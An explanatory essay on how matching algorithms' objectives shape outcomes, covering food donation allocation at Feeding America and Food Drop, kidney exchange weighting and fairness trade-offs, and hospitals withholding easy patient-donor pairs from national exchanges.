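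Soonbong Lee and Vahideh Manshadi of Yale and Daniela Saban of Stanford, who study online marketplaces, interviewed staff at Feeding America and its food banks. They learned that smaller agencies often wanted the food they passed up, but had nobody free to check Real-Time promptly or no means of collecting the food. Feeding America's managers already knew that agencies were short of people. Eric Davis, the charity's head of retail sourcing, told the food waste organisation ReFED in an interview, *Feeding America*, that the volunteers who run agencies were ageing and not always reliable. When Feeding America pushed food banks to pick up more donations, the food banks ran out of local groups and volunteers to do it.

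Real-Time's records could not show any of this. Under the Wisconsin manual, an agency presses "Reject" if it cannot collect a donation for any reason, so a pantry that has bare shelves but no van leaves the same record as one that rejects the donation because its shelves are full. A pantry that does not answer leaves even less information. According to Feeding America's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), Real-Time matches donations using each food bank's own rules and past donation patterns. If those patterns include missed offers, an agency that misses several will move down the list. Once it is below fourth place, it gets no offers, so it cannot show that it has since found a volunteer to monitor the phone.

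The mistake was to treat the agencies' silence as a sign that they did not want the food. The agencies were not gaming the system or misstating their need. But a rule that rewards quick acceptance gives an agency a reason to accept food it could do without, much as food banks did under the old queue for truckloads.

Something similar happened at 412 Food Rescue, a platform that asks volunteers to carry surplus food from donors to charities. Its algorithms for notifying volunteers were meant to increase participation, but *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Shi and colleagues that such algorithms led to severe disparities between areas. The paper also notes that volunteers change their behaviour in response to notifications. If pantries do the same, their response rates depend partly on how often Real-Time has contacted them.

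### Offering one donation to two agencies

Lee, Manshadi and Saban replaced the implicit objective with an explicit one that rewards both a high chance that somebody accepts the donation and allocations in proportion to need. Each agency has a fixed level of need, based on the area it serves. Several agencies receive an offer at the same time and have 45 minutes to answer. If more than one accepts, a ranking decides which gets the food.

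In a simplified example, agencies A and B have equal need. A has paid staff and accepts 80 per cent of offers, while B depends on volunteers and accepts 30 per cent. There is time for two rounds of offers, and each agency's acceptance rate is the same in both.

| Schedule | A gets | B gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| B first, then A | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Both in each round, A wins ties | 91% | 7% | 2% |
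| Both in each round, B wins ties | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| B alone, then both, B wins ties | 39% | 51% | 10% |

Under the first schedule, which resembles the old tool, A gets 13 times as much food as B. Putting A first saves time but no food, because the chance that neither agency accepts is 14 per cent in either order. Responsiveness does affect losses when the list is long and the tool stops after four offers, because losses then depend on which four agencies receive them. Offering to both at once cuts losses to 2 per cent, and letting B win ties does not increase them. Only the last schedule, which gives B a head start, sacrifices some food to make the split more equal.

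To choose between such schedules, Lee, Manshadi and Saban use dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the last round. Suppose a donation to B is worth 1, but one to A is worth only 0.6 because A has already received a lot. In the last round any acceptance is better than a loss, so both agencies should get an offer. The expected value of reaching that round is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.636

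This is more than the 0.6 gained if A accepts now, so the first offer should go to B alone. If a donation to A were worth 0.8, waiting would be worth only 0.748, and both agencies should get an offer immediately. There is less to gain from waiting as time runs out, so the offers are *nested*, meaning that each round includes every agency from the round before and may add others.

### Why each donation affects the next

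Nobody knows when the next donation will come or which agencies will be able to collect it. A *greedy* policy finds the best schedule for each donation as though no more were coming.

Suppose A and B each have a fair share of 100 donations a year, and the objective ignores anything an agency receives beyond its share. The first 100 donations arrive in the daytime, when both agencies are open. The next 100 arrive in the evening, when only A has anyone on duty. The greedy policy values both agencies equally until one reaches its share, so it offers every daytime donation to both. If a coin toss settles ties, A gets about 78 and B about 21. In the evening, A can take only 22 more within its share, so about 121 donations count in total.

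Lee, Manshadi and Saban's policy instead subtracts a penalty from the value of giving more to an agency that has already received food. Suppose the penalty is large enough to favor B whenever A has received more. The two agencies then get about 45 daytime donations each, and about nine are lost. But A still has room for 55 in the evenings, so the total that counts is about 145. The policy loses a few donations early on but leaves room in A's share for times when no other agency can take food, without having to predict those times. Lee, Manshadi and Saban prove strong performance guarantees for the policy, which become optimal in certain limiting cases, and show that the greedy policy has no comparable guarantee.

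The penalty also handles refusals better than the old truckload queue did, because an agency that declines a donation keeps its priority. The fixed measure of need is cruder because, like the goal factor, it does not change when a factory closes or a pantry's freezer is full.

### What Feeding America adopted

When the researchers tested their algorithm in a simulator, using MealConnect data from different parts of the country, it substantially reduced lost donations and improved equity among agencies. According to the summary at the top of Levitt's article, Feeding America's updated system steers more food to smaller food banks and reduces waste, but the results in the article come from the simulator.

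Feeding America adopted only some of the recommendations. It describes the main one as changing how long agencies have to respond, so that more offers can go out for each donation. Neither account reports that the charity adopted simultaneous offers or the penalty. The project began in January 2024, but the Wisconsin manual from January 2025 still gives agencies 90 minutes to respond, so the change either came later or had not reached every food bank.

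A shorter response window would probably help small agencies only a little. In the example, if each agency's chance of answering builds up steadily over time, halving the window lowers A's chance per offer from 80 to 55 per cent and B's from 30 to 16 per cent, but the tool can go through the list twice in the same three hours. A gets 76 per cent of donations, B gets 10 per cent instead of 6, and losses stay at 14 per cent. Losses would fall if the extra offers went to agencies further down the list, as they might in practice, but A would still come first.

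Better evidence for a similar penalty comes from field experiments at VolunteerMatch, a website that lists volunteer roles at nonprofits. Everyone in a zip code saw the same roles in the same order, so some nonprofits had far more applicants than they needed and others had none. Saban, Manshadi and two colleagues wrote an algorithm that moved a role down the list once people had shown interest in it. In large experiments in Dallas-Fort Worth and Southern California, the number of roles with at least one response rose by 8 per cent, with no significant fall in total sign-ups. VolunteerMatch made the algorithm its default. Saban concludes that greater equity sometimes reduces efficiency only a little. This is also true of the tie-breaking rule in the example, but not of B's head start.

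### Food Drop in Indiana

Buyers sometimes reject a truckload of food, perhaps because a few boxes are damaged. Food Drop, a programme of the Indy Hunger Network, sends such loads to food banks instead of landfill. An employee used to choose the food bank, check that it would take the load, and put it in touch with the driver. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) report that a small percentage of the possible recipients got most of the donations. They built a platform to replace the manual matching, and the network has used it since April 2024.

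Their rule compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and sends the load to whichever has received less food so far per food-insecure person it serves. Choosing the less-served of two candidates evens out allocations surprisingly well. When balls fall into bins at random, the gap between the fullest bin and the average keeps growing as more balls fall, but when each ball goes to the emptier of two random bins, the gap doesn't depend on the number of balls.

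The rule never makes a driver travel farther than three times the length of the shortest route that passes through a food bank. Suppose that on the shortest route the food bank is *a* miles from the start and *b* miles from the destination. The food bank nearest the start is at most *a* miles away, so the drive there and back is at most 2*a* miles. The drive from the start to the destination is at most *a* + *b* miles. The whole trip is therefore at most 3*a* + *b* miles, which is no more than 3(*a* + *b*). The same argument works for the food bank nearest the destination.

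Mertzanidis and colleagues also prove that no rule can keep drivers' detour limit below three and still guarantee meaningful fairness. Their proof uses an example with *n* equally populous towns, one of which has its nearest food bank down a long side road. If the limit is below three, only drivers who both start and finish in that town can go there. They make up 1 in *n*² of all drivers, but the food bank's fair share of loads is 1 in *n*. With ten towns, it gets one load in a hundred instead of one in ten.

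Simulations for several states compared the rule with three alternatives. Inequality here is the amount of food per person at the best-served food bank divided by the amount at the worst-served, so 1 is perfect equality. Distances are multiples of the driver's shortest route through a food bank.

| Rule | Indiana: inequality | Indiana: average and longest trip | California: inequality | California: average and longest trip |
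|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 1.0015 | 1.12 and 2.93 | 1.0045 | 1.06 and 2.92 |
| Shortest route | 2.04 | 1 and 1 | 3.94 | 1 and 1 |
| Least-served food bank anywhere | 1.0007 | 2.34 and 34.3 | 1.0035 | 3.55 and 79.7 |
| Least-served within a 60-mile detour | 1.0012 | 1.11 and 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.10 and 5.06 |

The 60-mile limit does slightly better than two choices on every measure in Indiana, but worse on every measure in California, where it leaves part of the north-east short of food. Two choices doesn't require finding the right distance limit for each state.

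The near-perfect equality should be interpreted with some caution. Each simulation ran for 50,000 loads, and the average load was set to the amount Food Drop receives in a day, so each run covers about 137 years of donations at the current rate. The proof of fairness assumes that drivers start and finish in places roughly in proportion to the number of food-insecure people there. Even if they do, its bound on inequality becomes informative only when loads outnumber food-insecure people. The simulations compare the rule with other algorithms, not with the employee's past choices.

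The mathematical model assumes that food banks accept whatever they are offered. On the real platform they can refuse, and the algorithm then searches for another recipient. After the fifth refusal a person takes over, whereas Real-Time stopped after the fourth. Under the two-choices rule, a food bank that misses an offer becomes more likely to come first the next time a driver passes nearby, rather than moving down a list, because it has received less food than if it had accepted.

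## What kidney exchange programmes choose to maximise

People with kidney failure often have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney, but their body would reject it. Kidney exchange programmes let these patients trade donors. Software searches the patient-donor pairs for sets in which every patient can take a kidney from someone else's donor. Unlike most food charities, the programmes write their objectives as formulas, so researchers can rerun past decisions under a different objective and see who would have gained or lost.

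### Cycles, chains and sensitised patients

The simplest exchange is a swap between two pairs. In a three-way cycle, the first pair's donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor might otherwise back out once their own patient has a kidney. This is hard to organise, so most programmes limit cycles to between two and four pairs.

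A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who has no patient of their own. This donor gives to a patient in a pair, that patient's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. The last donor usually gives to someone on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys. If a donor backs out, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one, so chains can run longer than cycles.

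Some patients are much harder to match than others. A patient with blood group O can take a kidney only from a group O donor, while a patient with group AB can take one from any group. Sensitised patients have antibodies that rule out most donors, whatever the donor's blood group. US programmes measure sensitisation by CPRA (calculated panel reactive antibody), the percentage of deceased donors expected to carry something the patient cannot accept (OPTN, 2024). A patient with a CPRA of 98 can take a kidney from about one donor in fifty. Hard-to-match patients accumulate in exchange programmes because easier ones are matched and leave. Woodbury and Stewart report in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* that 56 per cent of patients in the US national pilot programme had a CPRA of 80 or more in June 2015.

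### The matching problem

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out the standard formulation. The software lists every permitted cycle and chain *c*. It sets x_c to 1 if it selects *c* and to 0 if it does not. The weight w_c is the sum of the weights of the patients whom *c* would serve. The software then solves:

maximise Σ w_c × x_c, so that each pair and each altruistic donor appears in at most one selected cycle or chain

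The constraint stops anyone from giving two kidneys. If every patient has a weight of 1, the score is simply the number of transplants.

Suppose pairs A, B and C can form a three-way cycle, and a sensitised patient H can swap only with A. The programme can use A once, so it must choose:

- A, B and C: three transplants, with H left out
- A and H: two transplants, with B and C left out

If A, B and C each have a weight of 1, the cycle scores 3 and the swap scores 1 + w_H. The programme serves H only if H's weight is more than 2. A weight of 1.5 would still leave H without a transplant here, though it might look like generous priority.

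Leaving out B and C may do less harm than it seems, because programmes typically search for matches several times a year (Kratz 2023, *Conflicting Objectives in Kidney Exchange*). B and C may well find another exchange next time, whereas H may not get another chance for years. Serving two patients today could therefore lead to more transplants in the long run, but an objective that counts only today's transplants does not include this benefit.

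### Programmes limited to two-way swaps

Roth, Sönmez and Ünver showed in 2005 that this conflict cannot arise in a programme that allows only two-way swaps. If a plan includes fewer patients than the maximum, the programme can enlarge it without dropping anyone already included. Suppose A is swapping with B, while H could swap only with A, and C only with B. The programme can pair A with H and B with C instead, which keeps both original patients and adds two more. It can therefore start with any patient it wants to favour, provided that patient can swap with someone, and enlarge the plan to the maximum while keeping that patient in it.

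A programme limited to two-way exchanges, however, gives up larger ones. In the example with the three-way cycle, it would serve A and H without any conflict, but only because it forbids the cycle that would have served three people. Carvalho, Caulfield and colleagues (2023), in *Penalties and Rewards for Fair Learning in Paired Kidney Exchange Programs*, simulated the Canadian programme and found that raising the limit from two pairs to three increased the share of patients who got a kidney from 81.8 to 84.5 per cent.

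Kratz proves that a programme can safely add some larger exchanges. A three-way cycle creates no conflict if every two of its three pairs could also swap directly. One or two such swaps are not enough. Chains with one altruistic donor and one pair are also safe, but a programme that allows all longer chains or all three-way cycles will sometimes have to choose between H and the larger number.

### How programmes set the objective

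The US national pilot assigns points to transplants. Before it revised the points, each transplant earned 100, plus another 125 if the patient had a CPRA of 80 or more. If no other points apply, transplants for A, B and C total 300 points and transplants for A and H total 325, so H gets the kidney.

A committee proposed new points in 2015, partly because a patient with a CPRA of 80 and one with a CPRA of 98 received the same bonus. The new bonus rises from 5 points at a CPRA of 20 to 2,000 at 100, so a patient at the top of the scale counts as much as 21 patients with no bonus. To test the change, UNOS, the organisation that ran the pilot, repeated 136 past searches. Matches for patients with a CPRA of 100 rose from 22 to 35, while total matches fell from 856 to 844. Matches for patients with a CPRA of 80 to 89 fell from 117 to 98, so some hard-to-match patients lost matches to patients who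 were even harder to match.

Even with 2,000 extra points, the most sensitised patients found a match in only 0.4 per cent of the searches they appeared in, up from 0.2 per cent. A scale that gave them more than 10,000 points produced nearly the same results. Points only affect the choice between medically possible exchanges, and these patients have very few. UNOS counted matches rather than completed transplants, and because it tested each search separately, the results leave out any later benefit from matching hard-to-match patients early. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* records that the pilot adopted the main changes.

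One weight works more like a constraint. OPTN (2019) gives 1,000,000 points to an "orphan" candidate, a patient whose donor gave a kidney in a failed exchange but who received none. Nobody thinks such a patient matters ten thousand times as much as another. The number is simply large enough that no realistic combination of other patients can outweigh it. (The pilot also gives points for matches within one hospital, which Stewart, Leishman and colleagues (2013), in *Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm To Incentivize Centers*, considered as a way to attract pairs that hospitals withhold.)

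Many European programmes instead rank their goals. The software optimises the first goal, then optimises each later goal without worsening the ones above it. The lower goals matter because plans commonly tie on the higher ones. *New Algorithms for Hierarchical Optimization in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Delorme, García and colleagues, 2023) found that a pool of 50 patients and three altruistic donors could have over 1,000 different plans with the maximum number of transplants.

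The UK's list, as Delorme and colleagues give it, is:

1. the most "effective two-way exchanges", meaning two-way swaps plus three-way cycles that contain a possible two-way swap
2. the most transplants
3. the fewest three-way cycles
4. the most links that could serve as a fallback if part of an exchange fails
5. the highest total score for the individual transplants

The first goal protects against failed exchanges. When someone in a three-way cycle falls ill, the other two pairs can still go ahead if they can swap directly. But this goal can lower the number of transplants. In the example, the swap between A and H counts as one effective two-way exchange, while the cycle of A, B and C counts as none unless two of its pairs could swap directly. Under the UK rule, H is therefore matched, although H's sensitisation plays no part in the decision.

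| Programme | What comes first | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, and the main Dutch programme | Transplants | A, B and C |
| United Kingdom | Effective two-way exchanges | A and H |
| CIAT, a Dutch pilot | Transplants for highly sensitised patients | A and H |
| US national pilot | Total points | A and H, by at least 325 points to 300 |
| Canada | Total points | A and H, by 325 points to 300 |

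According to Kratz, most European programmes put the number of transplants first. These comparisons date from 2023, so some programmes may have changed their objectives by 2026. Delorme and colleagues expected the UK to make the number of transplants its first objective if it allowed longer chains. In the United States, OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* proposes only minor changes for clarity and efficiency. In 2025 and 2026, therefore, most European programmes probably still maximise transplants first, and the US pilot probably still maximises points.

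### The price of fairness

Researchers measure what it costs to favour sensitised patients by comparing the largest possible number of transplants with the number under the fairer rule:

price of fairness = (maximum − number under the fair rule) ÷ maximum

In the example, the price of fairness is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or one third. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, proved that in a very large pool without chains, it is at most 2/33, or about 6 per cent, even if the programme serves as many sensitised patients as possible before considering anyone else. With the mix of blood groups in the US population, the limit is about 1.5 per cent.

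Real pools are smaller, and fewer of their members are compatible. Dickerson and colleagues applied the same strict rule to 73 searches by the US pilot between 2010 and 2013. The average loss was 4.09 per cent of matches, or about half a match per search. About half the searches lost nothing, but the worst lost 33 per cent. The losses grew when the calculations included the risk of planned transplants falling through, as many do. In some searches, following the strict rule then meant giving up nearly all the expected benefit for exchanges that had little chance of going ahead.

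McElfresh and Dickerson (2018), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, designed a rule that favours sensitised patients until the cost becomes too high. Let S be the number of sensitised patients a plan serves and L the number of others. Policymakers choose a threshold Δ, and a plan then scores:

- 2S, if S and L differ by no more than Δ
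- S + L − Δ, if L is larger by more than Δ
- S + L + Δ, if S is larger by more than Δ

In the example, the swap between A and H has S = 1 and L = 1, so it scores 2. The three-way cycle has S = 0 and L = 3, so it scores 3 − Δ when Δ is below 3. The programme therefore serves H if Δ is above 1.

With two groups of patients, the price of fairness under this rule cannot exceed 2Δ divided by the largest possible number of transplants. If Δ is 10 per cent of that number, the loss is at most 20 per cent. This limit held when McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rule on 314 US exchanges. But the rule sometimes gave sensitised patients nothing when planned transplants were likely to fail. Another rule they tested guarantees sensitised patients a minimum share of the most transplants they could receive, but doesn't limit the loss to everyone else in this way. Policymakers have to decide which of the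 two guarantees they want.

### Weights chosen by the public

All these rules leave open who should decide which patients count for more. Freedman and colleagues asked the public. They first had 100 people recruited online name four characteristics a kidney policy ought to consider and four it ought not to. The most popular characteristics to consider were age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Age had an advantage because the researchers had given it as an example in the question.

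They then described eight imaginary patients, covering every combination of three characteristics: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and healthy otherwise or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between all 28 possible pairings of these patients. The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which sports statisticians also use to rank players. If patients i and j have scores p_i and p_j, the chance that a respondent prefers i is

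p_i ÷ (p_i + p_j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same person with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission had the lowest score, 0.003.

Using these scores directly as welfare weights would be a mistake. If one patient scores 1 and another 0.236, the model predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first. Those people need not think that saving the first is worth four times as much, and some may see only a slight difference. As weights, the scores would make one patient with the highest score outweigh more than 300 with the lowest, although nobody in the survey had to choose between one patient and several.

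Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the plan with the highest total score among those that reach that number. It would always choose A, B and C over A and H, whatever the public thought of H.

Even so, the scores had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood groups, such as a group O patient with a group A donor, because there are too few suitable donors for them. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1 made very little difference, so the effect came from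 how the profiles were ranked. Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say that a real programme would need to involve doctors, patients and donors.

### Whether the public's answers are stable

Surveys like this one usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answers again. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, they asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which were repeated in every session with the details in a different order.

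When one patient had an obvious claim, people almost never changed their minds. On the controversial questions, they departed from their more frequent choice about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with a little less than half the time if they had chosen at random. Their answers were less stable when they found a question difficult.

Random wavering would probably do little harm to Freedman and colleagues' method. It makes large majorities look smaller, but it reverses the order of two profiles only if they were already close. It would do more harm to an objective that depends on the exact size of the weights.

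Changes of mind are harder to deal with if they come from further thought. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when asked for their reasons, reversed their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another said that the hours a patient could work should not count, but later used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Averaging the earlier and later answers would give the abandoned view as much weight as the new one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a newer study that repeated six kidney questions twice within each of five sessions. This design can help separate momentary wavering within a session from a change of view between sessions.

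### Learned weights and the cost of using an altruistic donor

Weights can also come from simulating a programme over many years. Carvalho and colleagues divided pairs into 80 types by blood group and sensitisation, and gave every type the same weight at first. They then simulated almost 17 years of the Canadian programme, with a search every four months. If a type made up a larger share of the waiting pool than of new arrivals, they raised its weight. They repeated this 50 times.

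In 2015, the US committee considered learning its points from data but postponed the idea, partly because it did not yet know how to write a policy that would explain the resulting priorities to patients.

In Carvalho and colleagues' simulation, the best overall set of learned weights increased transplants by 6 per cent, cut the average wait by 24 per cent and raised fairness by 10 per cent compared with Canada's points. They measured fairness by the worst-off of five patient groups, ranked by sensitisation. A group scores badly if many of its members are still waiting relative to its share of arrivals.

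Most of the improvement in transplant numbers and waiting times came from a penalty for using an altruistic donor. Without a penalty, the software will use such a donor today for a chain that reaches just one easy-to-match patient. If each patient adds 1 to the score and using the donor subtracts 2, a chain must reach at least three patients to improve the score; otherwise the donor waits for a better opportunity. The penalty hardly reduced the number of altruistic donors the programme eventually used. With one set of learned weights, it used 99.6 per cent of them without a penalty and 97.3 per cent with a penalty of 2, but the share of patients who got a kidney rose from 80.8 to 85.0 per cent. A penalty of 5 was too high and reduced the share to 81.0 per cent.

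| Rule | Patients who got a kidney | Average wait, in months | Fairness to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80.9% | 29.5 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights and penalty | 84.8% | 23.9 | 0.64 |
| Canada's points | 80.8% | 29.6 | 1.00 |
| Canada's points and penalty | 85.1% | 23.6 | 1.22 |
| Best learned weights and penalty | 85.6% | 22.6 | 1.10 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the penalty matters more than all the positive weights together. This is true of transplants and waiting times, but not of fairness. They give two fairness figures, 1.06 and 0.64, for equal weights with a penalty, and the numbers of patients left waiting in each group support 0.64. If 0.64 is right, the penalty alone does little for the most sensitised patients, who still need extra weight. Adding the penalty to Canada's existing points achieves nearly as much as the learned weights on transplants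 and waiting times, does better on fairness, and is much easier to explain to patients.

The result also depends on whose waiting time is measured. When Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to Canada's points, the average wait fell across all patients but rose from 13.6 to 14.8 months among those who received a kidney, because the programme was reaching more hard-to-match patients, who had already waited a long time. An objective that counted only recipients' waits would have scored this change as a failure.

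The simulation leaves out patients and donors who withdraw or die while waiting. Carvalho and colleagues see no reason for this to favour one rule over another. But a rule that holds altruistic donors back gives them more time to change their minds, so the real benefit of a penalty could be smaller than simulated.

Relaxing a constraint may achieve more than changing the weights. In *Unpaired Kidney Exchange*, Akbarpour, Combe and colleagues (2023) seek to minimise the average wait, and let a patient receive a kidney before or after their own donor gives one. In simulations with French data, 63 per cent of patients received a kidney, compared with less than 40 per cent under the usual methods. But some donors gave before their patients had received a kidney, and half of those patients waited more than 245 days for one. To shorten that wait, they propose offering these patients kidneys from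 deceased donors, with a living donor in the exchange giving a kidney to the waiting list in return each time.

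## Hospitals that keep their easy pairs out of kidney exchange

A kidney exchange can match only the pairs that hospitals enrol. In the United States, a hospital that belongs to a national exchange may still arrange swaps among its own pairs, and many do. The pairs it can match internally are mostly the easy ones, which the exchange needs to find kidneys for its hard-to-match patients. If the software's only objective is to maximise transplants, hospitals have a reason to hold these pairs back.

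### How a hospital gains by withholding

Suppose hospital A has two pairs, a1 and a2, that can swap with each other. Pair a1 could instead join a three-way cycle with b1 and b2, two pairs from hospital B that have no other match. Ashlagi and Roth (2014) use an example of this kind in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*.

| What hospital A does | Transplants at A | Transplants at B | Total |
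|---|---|---|---|
| Enrols a1 and a2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeps both and swaps them itself | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The software chooses the cycle because it produces three transplants instead of two, which leaves a2 unmatched. Hospital A therefore does better by staying out, but then one fewer patient gets a kidney. Withholding pairs is a form of gaming, though A's doctors may only be trying to care for their own patients. Mike Rees, who directed one of the US exchanges, told Ashlagi and Roth that competition from matches at home hospitals was "becoming a real problem".

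An exchange could promise every hospital at least as many transplants as that hospital could arrange alone. Economists call this *individual rationality*. In the example, the software would then have to choose the swap, and one transplant in three would be lost.

### What the theorems prove

A programme limited to two-way swaps can promise to match every pair that hospitals could match internally and still arrange as many transplants as possible. This works because any plan that falls short of the maximum can be enlarged without dropping anyone already in it. *Transplant Center Incentives in Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005) gives these pairs first priority.

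But a hospital that gains by joining may gain even more by enrolling only some of its pairs. Roth and colleagues prove this with seven pairs, three at hospital A and four at hospital B. The possible swaps are:

- a1 with a2, b1 or b3
- a2 with b2 or b4
- a3 with b4
- b3 with b2 or b4

At most six of the seven patients can get a kidney. If the exchange leaves out one of A's patients, A can swap a1 with a2 itself and enrol only a3. The best plan for the remaining pairs then matches a3 with b4 and b2 with b3, so all of A's patients get kidneys. If the exchange instead leaves out one of B's patients, B can swap b3 with b4 itself, and the exchange will match b1 with a1 and b2 with a2. One hospital gains by withholding in either case, so no rule that always produces an efficient plan can make full enrolment every hospital's best choice in every case. Six patients still get kidneys here when a hospital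 withholds, but the one who goes without is now the other hospital's patient.

With three-way cycles, keeping even the basic promise can reduce the total number of transplants. Suppose a hospital has three pairs that can form a cycle, and two of them could each join a separate cycle with two outside pairs. Those two cycles would produce six transplants, but only two for the hospital's own patients. Keeping the promise means choosing the internal cycle, which produces three transplants in total. Ashlagi and Roth prove that a loss of half is the worst case when cycles have at most three pairs.

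The average loss is far smaller. In their simulation of 16 hospitals with about ten pairs each, the promise lowered the number of transplants from 88.8 to 88.1. When every hospital held back the pairs it could match internally, the total fell to 76.9, including the internal transplants. They also prove that, in almost every large pool, the promise prevents transplants for only about 1 per cent of pairs. The proof assumes that antibodies rule out fewer than half of donors for the average patient. This assumption fits patients in general better than the hard-to-match patients hospitals tend to enrol.

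### What US hospitals did

Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, matched anonymised records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 to the records of the three largest exchanges: the National Kidney Registry, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation and the national pilot. Of the 4,376 exchange transplants, 62 per cent took place within a single hospital, outside all three exchanges.

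Hospitals often misused group O donors, the only ones whose kidneys group O patients can take. In swaps that hospitals arranged internally, 22.8 per cent of group O donors gave to patients of other groups, compared with 6.5 per cent at the Registry. About half of those Registry kidneys went to highly sensitised patients, who may have had no other option, but almost none of the hospitals' did. If each group O kidney given to a patient of another group left one other patient without a transplant, matching the Registry's standard would have produced about 250 more transplants over the whole period.

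This is indirect evidence of withholding, because Agarwal and colleagues could not see which pairs each hospital had available. The patients' sensitisation also suggests withholding. Antibodies ruled out an average of 18 per cent of donors for patients in internal swaps and 35 per cent for patients the Registry matched.

Concern for their own patients does not fully explain which hospitals joined the Registry. Small hospitals can make the fewest matches internally, so they had the most to gain from joining, but they were the least likely to do so. About 30 per cent of hospitals performing 50 kidney transplants a year used the Registry, compared with about 80 per cent of those performing 250. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to cost. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for tests and staff time.

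These sums are small beside the value of a transplant, which Agarwal and colleagues put at $1.1 million, including savings on dialysis. But a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue per transplant and must cover the operation from that. If it values a transplant at $50,000 and enrolling a pair costs $10,000, the cost is a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than a hundredth of its value to society. A hospital that stays out because of the fees is responding honestly to a system in which it pays most of the costs and others receive most of the benefits, rather than gaming the exchange.

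Agarwal and colleagues estimated the total loss by simulating how many transplants could come from pools of different sizes. They estimated that the median hospital had nine donors a year and obtained 0.16 transplants per donor. The largest single-hospital programme, in San Antonio, had 109 donors and obtained 0.42 transplants per donor, while the Registry obtained 0.51. At the Registry's rate, the median hospital's nine donors would lead to about 4.6 transplants a year instead of 1.4.

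Across the country, the difference is about 500 transplants a year, or 63 per cent of the roughly 800 that exchanges and hospitals arranged. This assumes that hospitals' own pools resemble the Registry's. Other assumptions about the mix of patients give estimates between 432 and 645. A conservative estimate of 240, or 30 per cent, is close to the loss at hospitals outside the Registry alone. The country could gain 30 to 63 per cent more of these transplants if all exchange worked as well as the Registry's, but a particular reform might achieve much less.

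### Why rewarding the chance of a match goes wrong

Agarwal and colleagues treat the exchange as a buyer that rewards hospitals with transplants for enrolling pairs. If the exchange's objective ignores which hospital a patient comes from, a hospital's reward for enrolling a pair is the chance that the exchange will match that pair's patient. That chance can differ greatly from the number of additional transplants the pair makes possible.

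Write A–O for a pair with a group A patient and a group O donor. Such a pair needs an exchange only because the patient has antibodies against that particular donor. O–A pairs are much more common, and each needs a group O kidney from somewhere else. In a large pool with only these two blood groups and no other obstacles, the number of transplants is

f = 2 × (A–O pairs) + 1 × (A–A and O–O pairs) + 0 × (O–A pairs)

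Adding an A–O pair to the exchange allows two transplants, its own and that of an O–A pair that would otherwise go unmatched, while adding another O–A pair only increases competition for the same few kidneys.

Suppose a hospital has two A–O pairs that can swap with each other. It gets two transplants if it keeps them, but can expect only 1.6 if it enrols them, because each pair has a 0.8 chance of a match at the Registry. The simple formula implies that the exchange could produce four transplants with these pairs. In Agarwal and colleagues' more realistic simulation, the figure is just under three, still more than the two the hospital can arrange.

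| What the hospital enrols | Chance of a match | Additional transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donor with blood group O | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Easy pair, such as A–O, with low sensitisation | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Pair with the same blood group, with low sensitisation | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Hard pair, such as O–A, with low sensitisation | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The exchange therefore rewards hospitals too little for easy pairs and too much for hard ones. A hospital that responds to these rewards will enrol its hard O–A pairs and keep its easy A–O pairs out.

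Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best reward for a submission of type *i* is

pᵢ = ∂f/∂qᵢ − Aᵢ

Here qᵢ is the number of submissions of that type, ∂f/∂qᵢ is the number of additional transplants that one more submission makes possible, and Aᵢ is an adjustment. A hospital will keep enrolling pairs until the reward for the next one is worth less than what it gives up by enrolling that pair. The total benefit is greatest if the hospital stops when the additional transplants are worth less than what it gives up. Hospitals will therefore stop at the right point if the reward equals the additional transplants.

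The adjustment is needed because an exchange cannot hand out more transplants than it produces. If doubling the pool exactly doubles the transplants, the rewards add up to the number of transplants produced and the adjustment is zero. The Registry was already large enough that the average adjustment was about 0.0002 transplants per submission.

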